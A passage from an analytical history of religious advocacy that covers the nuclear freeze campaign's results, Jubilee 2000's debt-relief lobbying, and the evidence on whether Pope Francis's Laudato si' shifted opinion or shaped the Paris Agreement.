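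Campaigners gained access to Congress easily. The White House mostly responded to them with public relations, although Bush's administration later asked Forsberg to advise it on nuclear policy. The campaigners' clear success was in setting the agenda. The churches also have their strongest claim to credit there, because officials worried about religious voters and the moral standing of clergy.

The freeze campaigners failed to get their policy adopted. Wittner counts the early 1990s as a belated victory because the United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons. But by then the Soviet Union was collapsing or gone, and no one had negotiated the freeze proposed in 1980, so governments had no agreement to implement. The two governments did destroy missiles under the 1987 treaty, with inspectors watching, but on terms that came from Reagan's officials.

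The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and now has fewer than 13,000. The end of the Cold War accounts for much of that reduction, and the freeze campaign at most helped to start arms control talks earlier. There is no evidence for estimating the churches' share separately. Their largest contribution was probably the early organizing, without which a national campaign might have come too late for the 1982 elections.

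Part of the gain has since been lost. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited American and Russian strategic weapons. In July 2025, the Arms Control Association and Win Without War, both secular groups, had launched an "Appeal to Halt and Reverse the Arms Race," modeled partly on Forsberg's Call, and *Sojourners* endorsed it. The veterans who wrote about the appeal in *Sojourners* acknowledged that too few citizens were taking part to have a political effect, and that other issues seemed more urgent to most activists.

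## A biblical demand put to legislators: Jubilee 2000 and debt cancellation

Jubilee 2000, a coalition of churches, aid agencies and other groups that campaigned from 1996 to 2000, asked governments for much less than the nuclear freeze campaign had. It wanted rich governments to cancel debts that the poorest countries could not repay. In June 1999 those governments agreed to expand debt relief substantially, and in October 2000 a Republican Congress that had little liking for foreign aid approved $435 million toward the American share. Few religious campaigns since 1945 have come so close to getting the policy they asked for, although many of Jubilee 2000's own members in Africa, Asia and Latin America thought it was a bad policy.

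### The debt and the first relief plan

In the 1970s Western banks, full of deposits from oil exporters, lent heavily to developing countries, and governments and international lenders encouraged the borrowing. Interest rates then rose, the prices of farm goods and minerals fell, and in 1982 Mexico defaulted. The United States first arranged relief for middle-income countries like Mexico, whose collapse could have brought down American banks. The poorest countries owed most of their debt to governments and to lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which kept making new loans to cover payments on old ones. In 1996 these lenders started the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative, which for the first time reduced debts owed to the World Bank and the IMF. A country that qualified immediately made smaller payments, but it had to follow approved economic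 policies for several years before its creditors reduced the debt itself. Creditors wanted the delay because they feared moral hazard, the risk that forgiving bad loans would encourage more of them. According to Joshua Busby's *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007), only Uganda had completed the process by July 1998.

### From Leviticus to Cologne

In the early 1990s, Martin Dent, who taught at Keele University in England, had the idea of tying debt relief to the millennium. Leviticus 25 prescribes a jubilee every fiftieth year, when slaves go free and families return to land they have lost. The Jesuit magazine America pointed out that scholars have found no evidence that ancient Israel ever held one. The lack of evidence did the campaign little harm, since churchgoers only had to recognize the idea. David Beckmann, a Lutheran pastor and former World Bank economist who led the American Christian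 lobby Bread for the World, gave a different account of the campaign's origin. He wrote in Commonweal that the British activists were responding to African churches, which had called for debt forgiveness to mark the millennium.

Before Jubilee 2000, religious groups and development charities in the United States formed two coalitions between 1985 and 1993 to campaign on debt. Both broke up, partly because activists could not find a good way to influence policymakers. Jubilee 2000 gave the same cause a deadline and a story that church members already knew.

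British campaigners launched Jubilee 2000 in April 1996 with the support of Christian Aid and other charities. The American branch grew out of a religious working group on the IMF and the World Bank in 1997. It included the Catholic bishops' conference and the Episcopal, Methodist and Presbyterian churches, several of which had missionaries in indebted countries.

On 16 May 1998 campaigners formed a human chain in Birmingham, England, where the leaders of the G-8, the main industrial powers and Russia, were meeting. Most came from church groups and church-linked charities. Busby puts the crowd at 50,000. Eurodad's *Another Jubilee moment*, by a former campaigner, gives 70,000, and Advocacy International's *Jubilee 2000*, which describes the work of the campaign's British director, Ann Pettifor, gives 100,000. That November the campaign's national coalitions met in Rome and agreed to demand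 a one-time cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and open process.

When the G-8 met in Cologne in June 1999, tens of thousands of campaigners formed a ten-kilometer chain around the city center. Church bells rang, and protesters paraded a golden calf, the biblical symbol of worshipping riches. The day before, the G-7 industrial nations had promised to write off $70 billion of debt. Pettifor called it "too little," according to Anglican Journal's *$70 billion debt cancellation 'not enough,' says Jubilee 2000* (1999), but she credited the campaign with raising the offer from the $25 billion made in Birmingham a year earlier.

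Other things had changed in that year. Germany had elected a new chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, who was less opposed to relief than his predecessor, and in March President Clinton had announced a plan that set the outline of the Cologne agreement. Still, the creditors had little reason of their own to reopen an initiative less than three years old and barely tested. Lawrence Summers, who became Treasury secretary that summer, later told Busby that the administration could have refused without "a political disaster." If he was right, fear of losing votes does not explain the American decision, and the campaign's arguments and allies probably mattered more than its crowds.

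The campaign had its largest following in Britain, where it also had the least persuading to do because the chancellor of the exchequer, Gordon Brown, already favored debt relief and could approve it almost alone. He used the churches as an audience. According to HM Treasury's *Government to Remove Burden of Debt from Poorest Countries* (1999), he announced at a Downing Street seminar attended by religious leaders that Britain would give up debts owed to its export credit agency. A year later, according to Hansard (2000), he told the House of Commons that he had written to every member so that they could pass the latest news to their churches.

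### When moral campaigns succeed

Busby asks why some moral campaigns win over governments and others fail. He lists six conditions that can help: a calm international setting, an event that focuses attention, credible information, low cost, a frame (a way of describing the issue) that appeals to values already held in the national culture, and supportive policy gatekeepers. He concentrates on the last three because unsuccessful campaigns in the 1990s often had the first three too.

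Busby expects a cheap policy with a fitting frame to succeed, and calls this "cheap moral action." If the frame fits but the policy is expensive, the outcome depends on whether gatekeepers think the value is worth the cost. Gatekeepers are indifferent to a cheap policy with an ill-fitting frame, though an interested official may carry it through anyway. They are hostile to an expensive policy with an ill-fitting frame, which fails unless other countries apply pressure or campaigners find a better frame. The more gatekeepers a country has, the more arguments campaigners need. Busby thinks a good frame draws people's attention to one value they already hold instead of another, such as compassion instead of thrift, rather than converting them to new values.

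To test this on the G-7 countries, he measured cost by each country's share of the group's loans to 40 poor countries, and cultural fit by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that they were religious.

| Country | Share of G-7 loans | Religious people | Promised to cancel all its own loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.8% | 82.5% | September 1999 |
| Britain | 6.8% | 51.5% | December 1999 |
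| Italy | 9.5% | 84.6% | February 2000 |
| Canada | 1.6% | 73.4% | March 2000 |
| Germany | 14.6% | 63.7% (west), 31.3% (east) | April 2000 |
| France | 28.9% | 50.0% | April 2000 |
| Japan | 24.8% | 26.0% | April 2000 |

Busby classes Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States as cases of cheap moral action, Germany as costly moral action, and France and Japan as hostile. Small changes in his cutoffs would reclassify some countries. His cutoff for religion, 50 percent, puts Britain just above and France a fraction below, and his cutoff for cost, 14.3 percent, similarly separates Germany from the United States. He says the general pattern matters more than the exact thresholds, but cost alone explains that pattern about as well, since the three largest lenders were the last to agree. Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of religion from that of cost.

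Debt relief cost little everywhere compared with other moral causes. No G-7 country's loans to these borrowers exceeded one percent of its national income. In *Is There a Constituency for Global Poverty?*, Busby adds that no powerful interest group stood to lose from debt relief, whereas fossil fuel companies oppose climate policy and the gun lobby opposes limits on small arms. He does not expect campaigners to repeat the success easily on such issues.

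### The gatekeepers in Washington

Clinton promised in September 1999 to cancel everything the poorest countries owed the United States, but only Congress could approve the money, and other creditors held back to see whether it would. Busby names Summers and six Republican committee or subcommittee chairmen as the gatekeepers. He interviewed Summers, one of the chairmen and aides to several others. These interviews are better evidence of individual motives than his comparison of countries.

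The religious argument worked most clearly on Spencer Bachus of Alabama, a very conservative Southern Baptist. In early 1999 he took over the House subcommittee that could have blocked a debt relief bill. Members of a Catholic parish and a Presbyterian church in his district visited him, and by Beckmann's account he was moved and agreed to cosponsor a bill. He later held up a statement by John Paul II in committee and said he did not see how any Christian could read it and disagree. According to Beckmann, Summers said Bachus had convinced him that debt relief had support in both parties.

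Summers himself changed his mind for financial reasons. The debts would never be repaid, and he thought it "phony" to keep lending countries money so they could make payments on old loans. Jim Leach of Iowa, who chaired the House Banking Committee and introduced the campaign's bill in March 1999, also saw the question mainly as a financial one. Tom Hart, the Episcopal Church's lobbyist, and other campaigners had approached him because they wanted a Republican sponsor.

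John Kasich of Ohio, chairman of the House Budget Committee, liked the idea that relief would free money for schools and clinics. He was known for cutting spending, so his support reassured colleagues who distrusted foreign aid. He also introduced them to Bono, the Irish singer of U2 and by then the campaign's best-known lobbyist. Bono had concluded that he had no time to build a mass movement in the United States and should go straight to the people who could stop the bill.

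Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used to compare foreign aid to throwing money down "ratholes." Bono met him in September 2000, explained the biblical jubilee, and said afterwards that Helms had wept. Busby thinks the tears may be a legend. Mark Lagon, who worked for Helms, remembered him as "a bit choked up" and insistent that the money not feed corruption. Lagon also said that Christian conservatives had reached Helms before Bono did, and estimated that Helms could bring along as many as 25 of the most conservative senators. Helms's support came after the House had already voted in July, by 216 to 211, to add $155 million for debt relief, with 26 Republicans in favor.

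Sonny Callahan of Alabama and Phil Gramm of Texas gave way under pressure. Callahan, whose subcommittee controlled foreign aid spending, wanted safeguards and delayed the money. He complained to Busby that he had "incurred the wrath of the church community worldwide" and said members were hearing from churches in their districts. He let the money through once he saw its supporters had the votes to overrule him. His account is the strongest evidence that churches made a difference, because he was on the other side and had no reason to flatter them. Gramm wanted stricter conditions. Pat Robertson, a conservative television preacher, urged his Texas viewers to contact the senator, and the final bill left out Gramm's conditions. Clinton could also have vetoed the whole budget, though Callahan said he ignored such threats.

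Congress approved the $435 million on 25 October 2000, along with the release of $550 million from IMF gold sales. It had voted a first $110 million the previous November, after Catholic bishops spent the breaks in their annual meeting telephoning members of Congress and officials. Jubilee 2000 had sent about 250,000 letters in two years, and its national rally in April 2000 drew only 6,000 people. The freeze campaign had brought nearly a million people to New York but failed to get its policy adopted. Jubilee 2000 needed far fewer people because its demand cost little and its supporters included constituents and allies whom Republican chairmen trusted.

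### Japan without Leviticus

Only about a quarter of Japanese people called themselves religious, and most of those did not belong to a tradition that reads Leviticus. Japan was also one of the two largest lenders. Its Finance Ministry believed that loans had paid for the roads and ports behind the growth of Malaysia, Thailand and South Korea. It also believed that cancelling debts would teach borrowers not to repay and cut them off from credit. In April 2000 Christianity Today reported that Kenya's Anglican archbishop had told the Japanese that cancellation was a question of justice, and that he had found Tokyo skeptical.

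Japan nevertheless promised full cancellation of its own loans that month, before hosting the G-8 in Okinawa in July. Campaigners and other governments had recast the issue as a test of whether Japan was a responsible member of the international community. The argument suited Japan, whose constitution restricted its military role and which had used foreign aid to earn standing abroad. It also helped the Foreign Ministry in its dispute with the Finance Ministry. Takehiko Nakao, a senior Finance Ministry official, told Busby that Japan tends to support an initiative when all the other G-7 members do. The government at first refunded debt payments as grants and decided on outright cancellation only in December 2002.

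Busby treats this as a successful reframing. He argues that nobody coerced Japan, since the other creditors had no penalty to impose. But Nakao's explanation sounds as much like peer pressure as like a moral appeal. Busby's theory also becomes hard to disprove if any wish to look good abroad counts as a value. Churches probably influenced Japan mostly by persuading Washington and London, which left Tokyo nearly isolated.

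### Counting the signatures and the money

Campaigners handed a petition with 17 million signatures to Schröder in Cologne in June 1999. On 7 September 2000 they presented the petition to the UN secretary general, Kofi Annan. Scoop's *The World's Largest Petition* reported more than 21 million signatures, although the last official tally was 19.8 million. The final count, from December 2000, was 24,319,181 signatures from 166 countries, according to Guinness World Records' *Most signatories to a petition (hand-signed)*.

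The dollar figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The $70 billion promised at Cologne appears to be the face value of the debts. Busby's figure of $27 billion for the same summit counts only relief beyond earlier offers, in net present value, which is what future payments are worth today. That was far below face value because many of the loans carried very low interest. By September the package was reported to be $90 billion.

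The $34 billion figure comes from *Debt Relief for the Poorest Countries* (2000), by Köhler and Wolfensohn, who headed the IMF and the World Bank. It covers the payments that 22 countries would no longer have to make once they had completed the program. Delivery was slower. Jubilee Scotland's *The story so far* reports that only eight countries had completed the program by May 2003, when creditors had cut $36.3 billion of debt.

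Thirty-seven countries have now received more than $100 billion in debt relief, according to the World Bank's *Relieving the World's Poorest Countries of Unmanageable Debt Burdens*. Somalia became the thirty-seventh in December 2023. The total includes relief under a second program, agreed in 2005, in which the World Bank, the IMF and the African Development Bank cancelled most of what these countries still owed them. The IMF's *Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative and Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative (MDRI)* (2019) puts the cost at $76.2 billion for the first program and $43.3 billion for the second, in present value at the end of 2017.

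Jubilee 2000 can fairly be credited with helping to bring about the 1999 expansion of the 1996 debt relief initiative. By Busby's account, the expansion more than doubled the relief on offer. Former campaigners often credit Jubilee 2000 with the whole $100 billion, but officials had designed the 1996 initiative largely on their own, and the 2005 program followed a later campaign and strong British pressure.

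The relief did reach government budgets. Busby cites World Bank estimates that debt payments fell from 23.5 percent of these governments' revenue in 1998–99 to 11.7 percent in 2005. G-7 aid to the same countries, excluding debt relief, rose 37 percent between 1999 and 2004, mostly because of the United States, so rich countries did not simply take the money out of other aid.

### The southern campaigners' charge

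African campaigners launched Jubilee Afrika in Accra, Ghana, in April 1998. Northern campaigners mostly argued that the debts were unpayable, whereas the Africans called them illegitimate. They pointed to slavery and colonial rule and argued that, if anything, the rich countries owed Africa. The word "forgiveness", though natural in church, implied that the borrowers were at fault.

The disagreement mattered in practice because, if the debts were illegitimate, creditors had no right to attach conditions to cancelling them. African campaigners objected above all to structural adjustment, the packages of currency devaluation, privatization and budget cuts that the IMF and the World Bank required of borrowers. Several leaders of Jubilee Afrika had opposed these programs at home, and three had gone into exile. Leach's bill kept the link between relief and IMF programs, so the campaigners asked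 Congress not to support that part of it. They also complained that the Americans had drafted it without consulting them. Pettifor, the British director, later criticized the American lobbyists for the same reasons.

In November 1999 about a hundred delegates from Africa, Asia and Latin America met in Johannesburg and founded a separate movement, Jubilee South, which urged poor countries to repudiate their debts and demand reparations. Mader, Thorpe and Cannon (2020), in *Jubilee Debt Campaign*, attribute the rift partly to northern campaigners' greater access to technical skills, money and networks, which gave them disproportionate influence.

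American campaigners replied that they could not get Congress, the G-7 and the IMF to scrap the existing initiative and start again. They chose instead to make it faster and more generous and to direct the savings to reducing poverty. Beckmann also defended the conditions, which excluded governments that committed gross human rights violations or spent excessively on their armies, and required each government to discuss its plans for reducing poverty with its citizens. In Bolivia, the Catholic Church held meetings around the country where poor people could comment on the plan. In Uganda, public discussions revealed that more than half of the money for primary schools never reached them. Officials began announcing each payment on the radio and in newspapers, and the World Bank estimated that losses fell below 10 percent.

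The Americans were probably right about Congress. A five-vote margin in the House left no room for unconditional cancellation, and even Helms wanted protection against corruption. Countries that refused relief would also have needed new IMF loans, with similar conditions. But the new poverty plans still promoted privatization and open markets. The southern campaigners were also right that the people who would live under the conditions had almost no say in the bill. The religious argument won conservative votes in Washington partly because it presented debt relief as charity, a description the southern campaigners had rejected from the start.

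### Debt after the jubilee

The lenders designed HIPC as a one-time program and have closed it to new countries. Only Eritrea and Sudan could still qualify. Many poor countries have since borrowed again. The 78 mainly low-income countries that can borrow from the World Bank's fund for the poorest owed a record $1.2 trillion abroad in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *Developing countries' debt outflows hit 50-year high during 2022-2024*. The United Nations (2025) reported that two-thirds of low-income countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Development Finance International's *Solving the Debt Service Crisis* (2025) estimates that debt payments take an average of 45 percent of government revenue across the global South, about twice the level in low-income countries before the relief programs. Cancellation reduced the debts of the countries that received it but did not change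 borrowing or lending practices.

Pope Francis renewed the demand for the Catholic Church's Holy Year of 2025. Caritas Internationalis, the Church's network of aid agencies, ran a campaign called "Turn Debt into Hope," which groups such as the Africa Faith and Justice Network joined. Francis also commissioned a report from about 30 experts led by Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Martín Guzmán, a former economy minister of Argentina. The Vatican published the Jubilee Report on 20 June 2025, after Francis's death. *New Vatican-backed push for debt cancellation gains steam* (Miolene, 2025) reports that the experts see a "moral obligation" to start a second HIPC initiative.

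The commission took up part of the southern campaigners' older argument by holding both lenders and borrowers responsible. Guzmán explained in the Bretton Woods Project's *A Jubilee 2025 call for a fair debt architecture* (2025) that money from international lenders often goes to repay other creditors instead of helping a country recover. The commission wants longer repayment periods and lower interest for some countries, and cuts in the debt itself for others.

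Busby's conditions are harder to meet now than in 1999. At that time, governments and international institutions held $148 billion of the poorest countries' $170 billion in long-term public debt, so an agreement among the G-7 covered much of it. Bondholders and newer lenders such as China now hold a much larger share, and private lenders took little part in the first initiative.

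## Papal encyclicals and world summits: Laudato si' and the Paris Agreement

Jubilee 2000 spent four years bringing church members and legislators together over debt. Pope Francis had less time, and his cause, climate change, would cost governments more. On 18 June 2015 he published *Laudato si'* ("Praise be to you"), the first encyclical devoted to the environment, and that December nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Admirers credit him with changing public opinion and helping diplomats reach the agreement. Researchers have tested the first claim with surveys and experiments, and found small changes that depended heavily on people's politics. The evidence for the second is mostly the timing of the encyclical and praise from officials.

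### What Francis taught

Francis called climate change "one of the principal challenges facing humanity in our day," in a passage that National Catholic Reporter quotes. He accepted that volcanoes, the solar cycle and the earth's orbit also affect the climate, but cited a solid scientific consensus that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the recent warming. He blamed dependence on fossil fuels first, then deforestation. He described the climate as a common good that belongs to everyone.

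Much of the encyclical is about the poor, who depend most on farming and fishing and can least afford to move when a harvest fails or the sea rises. Francis wrote that rich countries owed poor ones an "ecological debt" for the resources they had used and the pollution they had caused. African members of Jubilee 2000 had already argued similarly that rich countries were the ones in debt.

Francis traced environmental damage to what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating nature as raw material to be controlled and of trusting technology and markets to fix the problems they cause. He admired medicine and engineering, but worried about the power that technology gives to the few people who control it. He wanted governments to replace fossil fuels without delay, starting with coal, and to make international agreements they could enforce. He distrusted trading in carbon credits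 because he feared it would let rich countries go on consuming as before. Many economists think a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, so he disagreed on this point with people who shared his aims.

The Church expects Catholics to accept the teaching of an encyclical, but Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) note in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* that some of its more specific assertions can count as "prudential judgments." The American bishops made a similar distinction in their 1983 letter on nuclear war, which also left room for Catholics who disagreed with the policy advice.

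### The timing

Francis timed the encyclical to contribute to the Paris conference. In January 2015 he told reporters on his plane that he wanted it to come out some time before the conference, and he complained that negotiators at the previous meeting, in Peru, had lacked courage. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which advises the Vatican, had already brought climate researchers to Rome. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary general, spoke at a Vatican meeting on climate that April, and the German climate physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber helped present the encyclical in June.

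In September Francis visited the United States and asked Congress for a courageous effort against environmental damage caused by human activity, but he did not use the words "climate change" in that speech. The next day he told the UN General Assembly that he was confident the Paris conference would reach effective agreements. He also attacked "a selfish and boundless thirst for power and material prosperity" (quoted in Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*).

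### How many Americans heard the message

Landrum and Vasquez (2020) describe in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* how American researchers hurried to collect data as soon as they learned that *Laudato si'* would cover climate change. Several teams therefore have data from before the encyclical's release, which scholars of earlier religious campaigns rarely had.

NORC's *New Survey On Americans' Views On Papal Encyclical On Climate Change* (2015) reported that fewer than one in three Americans, and 40 percent of Catholics, knew of the pope's efforts on global warming. Only 23 percent of the Catholics who knew about the encyclical, or about one in eleven of all Catholics, had heard of it at Mass. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015) reported that by October, after the papal visit, 18 percent of Catholics had heard his views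 discussed at least a little in church, while 56 percent had come across them in the media. The 1983 letter had also spread well through newspapers and badly through parishes.

### What changed between spring and autumn

Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason University and Yale gave the most favorable account in *The Francis Effect* (2015). They questioned the same 900 people between 27 February and 10 March, before the encyclical, and again between 30 September and 19 October, just after the pope's visit. According to National Catholic Reporter, the share who thought global warming was happening rose by 4 points to 66 percent among Americans and by 10 points to 74 percent among Catholics. The share who said they were worried rose by 8 points among Americans and 11 among Catholics, to about 60 percent in each group. The largest changes concerned the people Francis had emphasized,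 with the share of Catholics who expected warming to harm the world's poor rising by 20 points to 62 percent.

Catholics were probably about a fifth of the sample, so belief in global warming must have risen by only two or three points among everyone else, compared with 10 points among Catholics. This difference is the best sign in the data that the pope had an effect. But a fifth of 900 is fewer than 200 people, and in a group that small the 10-point change could easily be several points too high or too low.

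People's own accounts of the pope's influence are hard to interpret. About a third of Catholics said he had influenced their views on global warming, but two-thirds of that third chose "a little," and only 4 percent of Catholics said their views had changed in the past year. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015), a separate survey of 1,330 adults that October, found that 20 percent of Catholics and 5 percent of others reported an influence. People are often bad at knowing why they believe something, and mentioning the pope in a question encourages them to give him some credit.

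In another poll, the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College questioned 911 adults in September. Fifteen percent said the encyclical had made them more convinced that warming was happening and required action, while 3 percent said they were less convinced. The researchers, writing for Brookings, called this a "slight impact." They found that 70 percent of Americans saw solid evidence of warming, a level the poll had not recorded since autumn 2008, but people also pointed to drought and the weather they had seen themselves. Quartz went much further in its headline, which credited one speech with a shift of 10 to 20 points.

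Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to separate the pope's effect on opinion from that of other events in 2015. They used a survey of the same Americans in March and October, apparently the one behind *The Francis Effect*, to compare Catholics who attended church at least once a week with everyone else. Drought or the news should have affected both groups alike. The weekly churchgoers moved further toward thinking that Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more about global warming, and this result was statistically significant. They also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, and those who had doubted it became less doubtful, but both results narrowly missed significance.

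Their comparison is better than a simple before-and-after figure, and it could understate the effect, because the other group had heard about the pope too. It still assumes that nothing else in those seven months affected devout Catholics differently from the other group. The pope's popular visit in September may have done so because they admired him, whatever they thought of his teaching. The two researchers also found that support for action grew more among people who became more certain that warming was real than among people who only came to see action as a religious duty. If that is right, Francis persuaded churchgoers mainly by vouching for the science.

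### Comparing people who knew about the encyclical with people who did not

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They interviewed 1,381 adults by telephone in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 in the two weeks after it, including extra Catholics so that they could study them separately. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics followed the same pattern.

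Conservative Catholics had to choose between their pope and their political allies. In a Pew survey taken before the encyclical, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats but only 24 percent of Catholic Republicans said that people were warming the climate. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for the Republican presidential nomination, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum, a Catholic former senator, advised the Church to leave science to scientists. Ordinary conservative Catholics seem to have reasoned similarly. Those who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis less credible on climate change than did those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him more credible.

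These effects were small. On Li and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no relationship, the extra polarization among people who knew about the encyclical was about 0.1. Political leaning on its own (0.32) and conservative news use (0.29) were stronger predictors of a person's view of climate change, while being Catholic (0.01) predicted almost nothing.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison. Strong partisans follow the news more closely, so they may already have been polarized when they heard of the encyclical. The team re-interviewed 602 people after the release. The 175 who had learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarized, and most people's concern about the climate hardly changed. The evidence for a backlash on climate change itself is therefore weak, but the evidence that people judged the pope by their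 politics is stronger, because that pattern also appeared among those interviewed twice.

Asheley Landrum and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied the same 602 people in a 2017 article. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. It did raise the pope's credibility on the subject, mainly among liberals, and people who found him more credible accepted more of his message. Landrum compared him to a politician who "excited his base." This indirect effect is hard to prove, since people who already agree with a speaker tend to find him credible.

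### Experiments with a reminder of the pope

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who receives a message, so the results don't depend on who chooses to follow the news. In May 2016 Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults online. They showed half of them a photograph of Francis and asked how familiar they were with his views on climate change. Jacobs's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* reports that 51 percent of those who saw the photograph called climate change a moral issue, compared with 46 percent of the others. Among Republicans the figures were 39 and 30 percent. Democrats who saw the photograph were more likely to feel personally responsible for causing climate change, at 64 percent against 56, but the share of Republicans who felt responsible was 36 percent in both groups.

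With about 600 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of five or six points, so it could explain the overall difference between 46 and 51 percent. The gain among Republicans is larger, but it comes from a smaller group. Calling something a moral issue also does not commit a person to any policy.

Pew Research Center ran a larger test, which Alper (2022) reports in *Appendix*. More than 3,000 Americans answered two questions about the environment. A third of them first read that many religious leaders, including Pope Francis, saw a religious duty to reduce environmental harm, another third read a similar sentence about scientists, and the rest read nothing. Compared with those who read nothing, the share who saw serious harm was one point lower among those who read about religious leaders and three points higher among those who read about scientists, but neither difference was statistically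 significant. Catholics who read either sentence were more likely to see harm than Catholics who read nothing. White evangelical Protestants who read about religious leaders were 10 points less likely to see it, though the group was too small for Pew to be confident of this. Neither sentence changed people's willingness to make sacrifices for future generations.

These designs give different answers because they measure different things. A before-and-after survey captures the effects of everything that happened in between, including the drought and the papal visit. A comparison based on awareness mixes the effect of the encyclical with the habits of people who follow politics. An experiment isolates a cause, but it measures answers given a minute after a one-sentence reminder on a screen, which is a much weaker influence than months of news or a sermon from one's own priest. The timing also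 differed, since Li and colleagues finished their interviews on 2 July, before the pope's visit to the United States, and Maibach's team finished after it. Taken together, the studies suggest that Francis moved some Catholics by a few points in 2015, mostly those who went to church every week or leaned left.

Nobody showed that the change lasted, and none of these teams questioned the same people after October 2015. Despite the title of Jacobs's article, Schuldt's experiment showed at most that a reminder still worked eleven months later, not that opinion had stayed where it was. BuzzFeed News' *It's Starting To Look Like God Won't Save Us From Global Warming* makes the opposite mistake, citing an Annenberg poll published in October 2016 as evidence that the effect had gone by then. Annenberg had collected the responses in June and July 2015, before the rise that Maibach's team reported.

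### The silence of the American bishops

Few Catholics heard about climate change in church, and the American bishops were partly responsible. In Religion News Service's *Study* (2021), Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke describe their findings from 12,077 columns that bishops published in the official newspapers and magazines of 171 of the country's 178 dioceses from June 2014 to June 2019. Only 93 columns, or 0.8 percent, mentioned climate change, and these came from 53 of the 201 bishops. Fifty-six columns described it as real or happening, 29 described it as urgent, and 14 affirmed the scientific consensus. Nine named a specific policy, such as the Paris Agreement. Six played down the pope's authority to teach on the subject.

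Bishops write most of their columns about Lent, vocations and parish life, so a low share would be normal for nearly any political issue, and the 0.8 percent figure is not as bad as it sounds. The columns that discussed the encyclical are more informative. Newswise reports that 211 columns referred to *Laudato si'*. Of these, 59 mentioned climate change and 59 mentioned abortion, although Francis had mentioned climate change 24 times and abortion once. So even when a bishop wrote about the encyclical, he usually left out its best-known subject.

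Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke think conservative politics explains much of the bishops' silence on climate change, and cite a survey in which 47 percent of responding bishops named Fox News as their main source of cable news. They concede that their counts cannot prove this, and that bishops may have acted on climate change in other ways. Some bishops may have feared an argument in a divided diocese. Whatever their reasons, the pope could not make them repeat his encyclical, whereas the bishops of 1983 had written and approved their letter themselves.

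Clergy in other churches are often quiet too. In Boston College's *Climate silence*, the psychologist Gregg Sparkman reports that nine in ten American Christian leaders believe people can do something about climate change, yet many say little about it to their congregations.

### The pope and the Paris negotiations

Even a large change in American opinion would not explain an agreement among nearly 200 governments. A pope could also influence diplomats without changing any voter's mind, as John XXIII tried to do in 1962. So the claim that Laudato si' influenced the Paris Agreement needs its own evidence, preferably records negotiators made at the time.

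When police cancelled a march in Paris for security reasons, organizers laid out thousands of pairs of empty shoes instead, including pairs sent by Pope Francis and Ban Ki-moon. In *Christian Social Movements for Action on Climate Change*, a master's project at Duke University, Elliott (2025) argues that public pressure was the key to the Paris Agreement and that the pope's shoes helped to push it "across the finish line." Newspapers noticed the shoes, but Elliott names no government that changed its position because of them, and it would be hard to say what effect one pair had among more than 10,000.

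UN officials praised the encyclical warmly. When it appeared, Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN's climate negotiations, said it would "have a major impact" and affirmed the moral case for protecting the most vulnerable. But this was a prediction, and her job was to persuade governments to agree, which a pope's endorsement could help her do. Her praise is therefore weak evidence of the encyclical's influence, as are Khrushchev's compliments to John XXIII.

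The main elements of the agreement were in place before Laudato si' was published in June 2015. Governments had decided in 2011 to finish a new climate agreement by 2015, so Francis did not put it on their agenda. In 2013 they agreed that each country would choose its own target, which avoided the dispute over imposed targets that had helped to wreck the Copenhagen conference of 2009. In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced goals for the two largest emitters. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from the 2005 level by 2025, and China's would stop rising around 2030. The European Union and the United States submitted their formal pledges in March 2015. China submitted its pledge on 30 June, twelve days after the encyclical, but its main goal was the one Xi had announced in November.

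American domestic politics also shaped the final text. Obama could not get a climate treaty through a Republican Senate, so his negotiators needed an agreement he could join on his own authority. On the last day in Paris, they objected that the draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets to cut emissions, which could have created a new legal duty. The conference changed the word to "should." There is no sign that the pope's speech won over conservative senators the way a religious appeal had won over Spencer Bachus on debt, and climate policy, unlike debt relief, faced opposition from powerful industries. If the speech had persuaded them, the Americans might have been able to accept a stronger text.

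Francis may still have helped in ways that are hard to document. The Holy See was only an observer in Paris, but he had the attention of leaders in Latin America, Africa and the Philippines, and his stress on the poor matched what many of their delegates were already demanding. His standing may also have made individual governments more reluctant to block a deal. But the government of Poland, one of the most Catholic countries in Europe, kept defending its coal industry inside the European Union. Without delegates' instructions or internal notes that mention the encyclical, the most reasonable conclusion is that Francis gave public support to an agreement that governments were already close to making. They would very probably have reached a similar one without him.

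### The agreement and the encyclical since 2015

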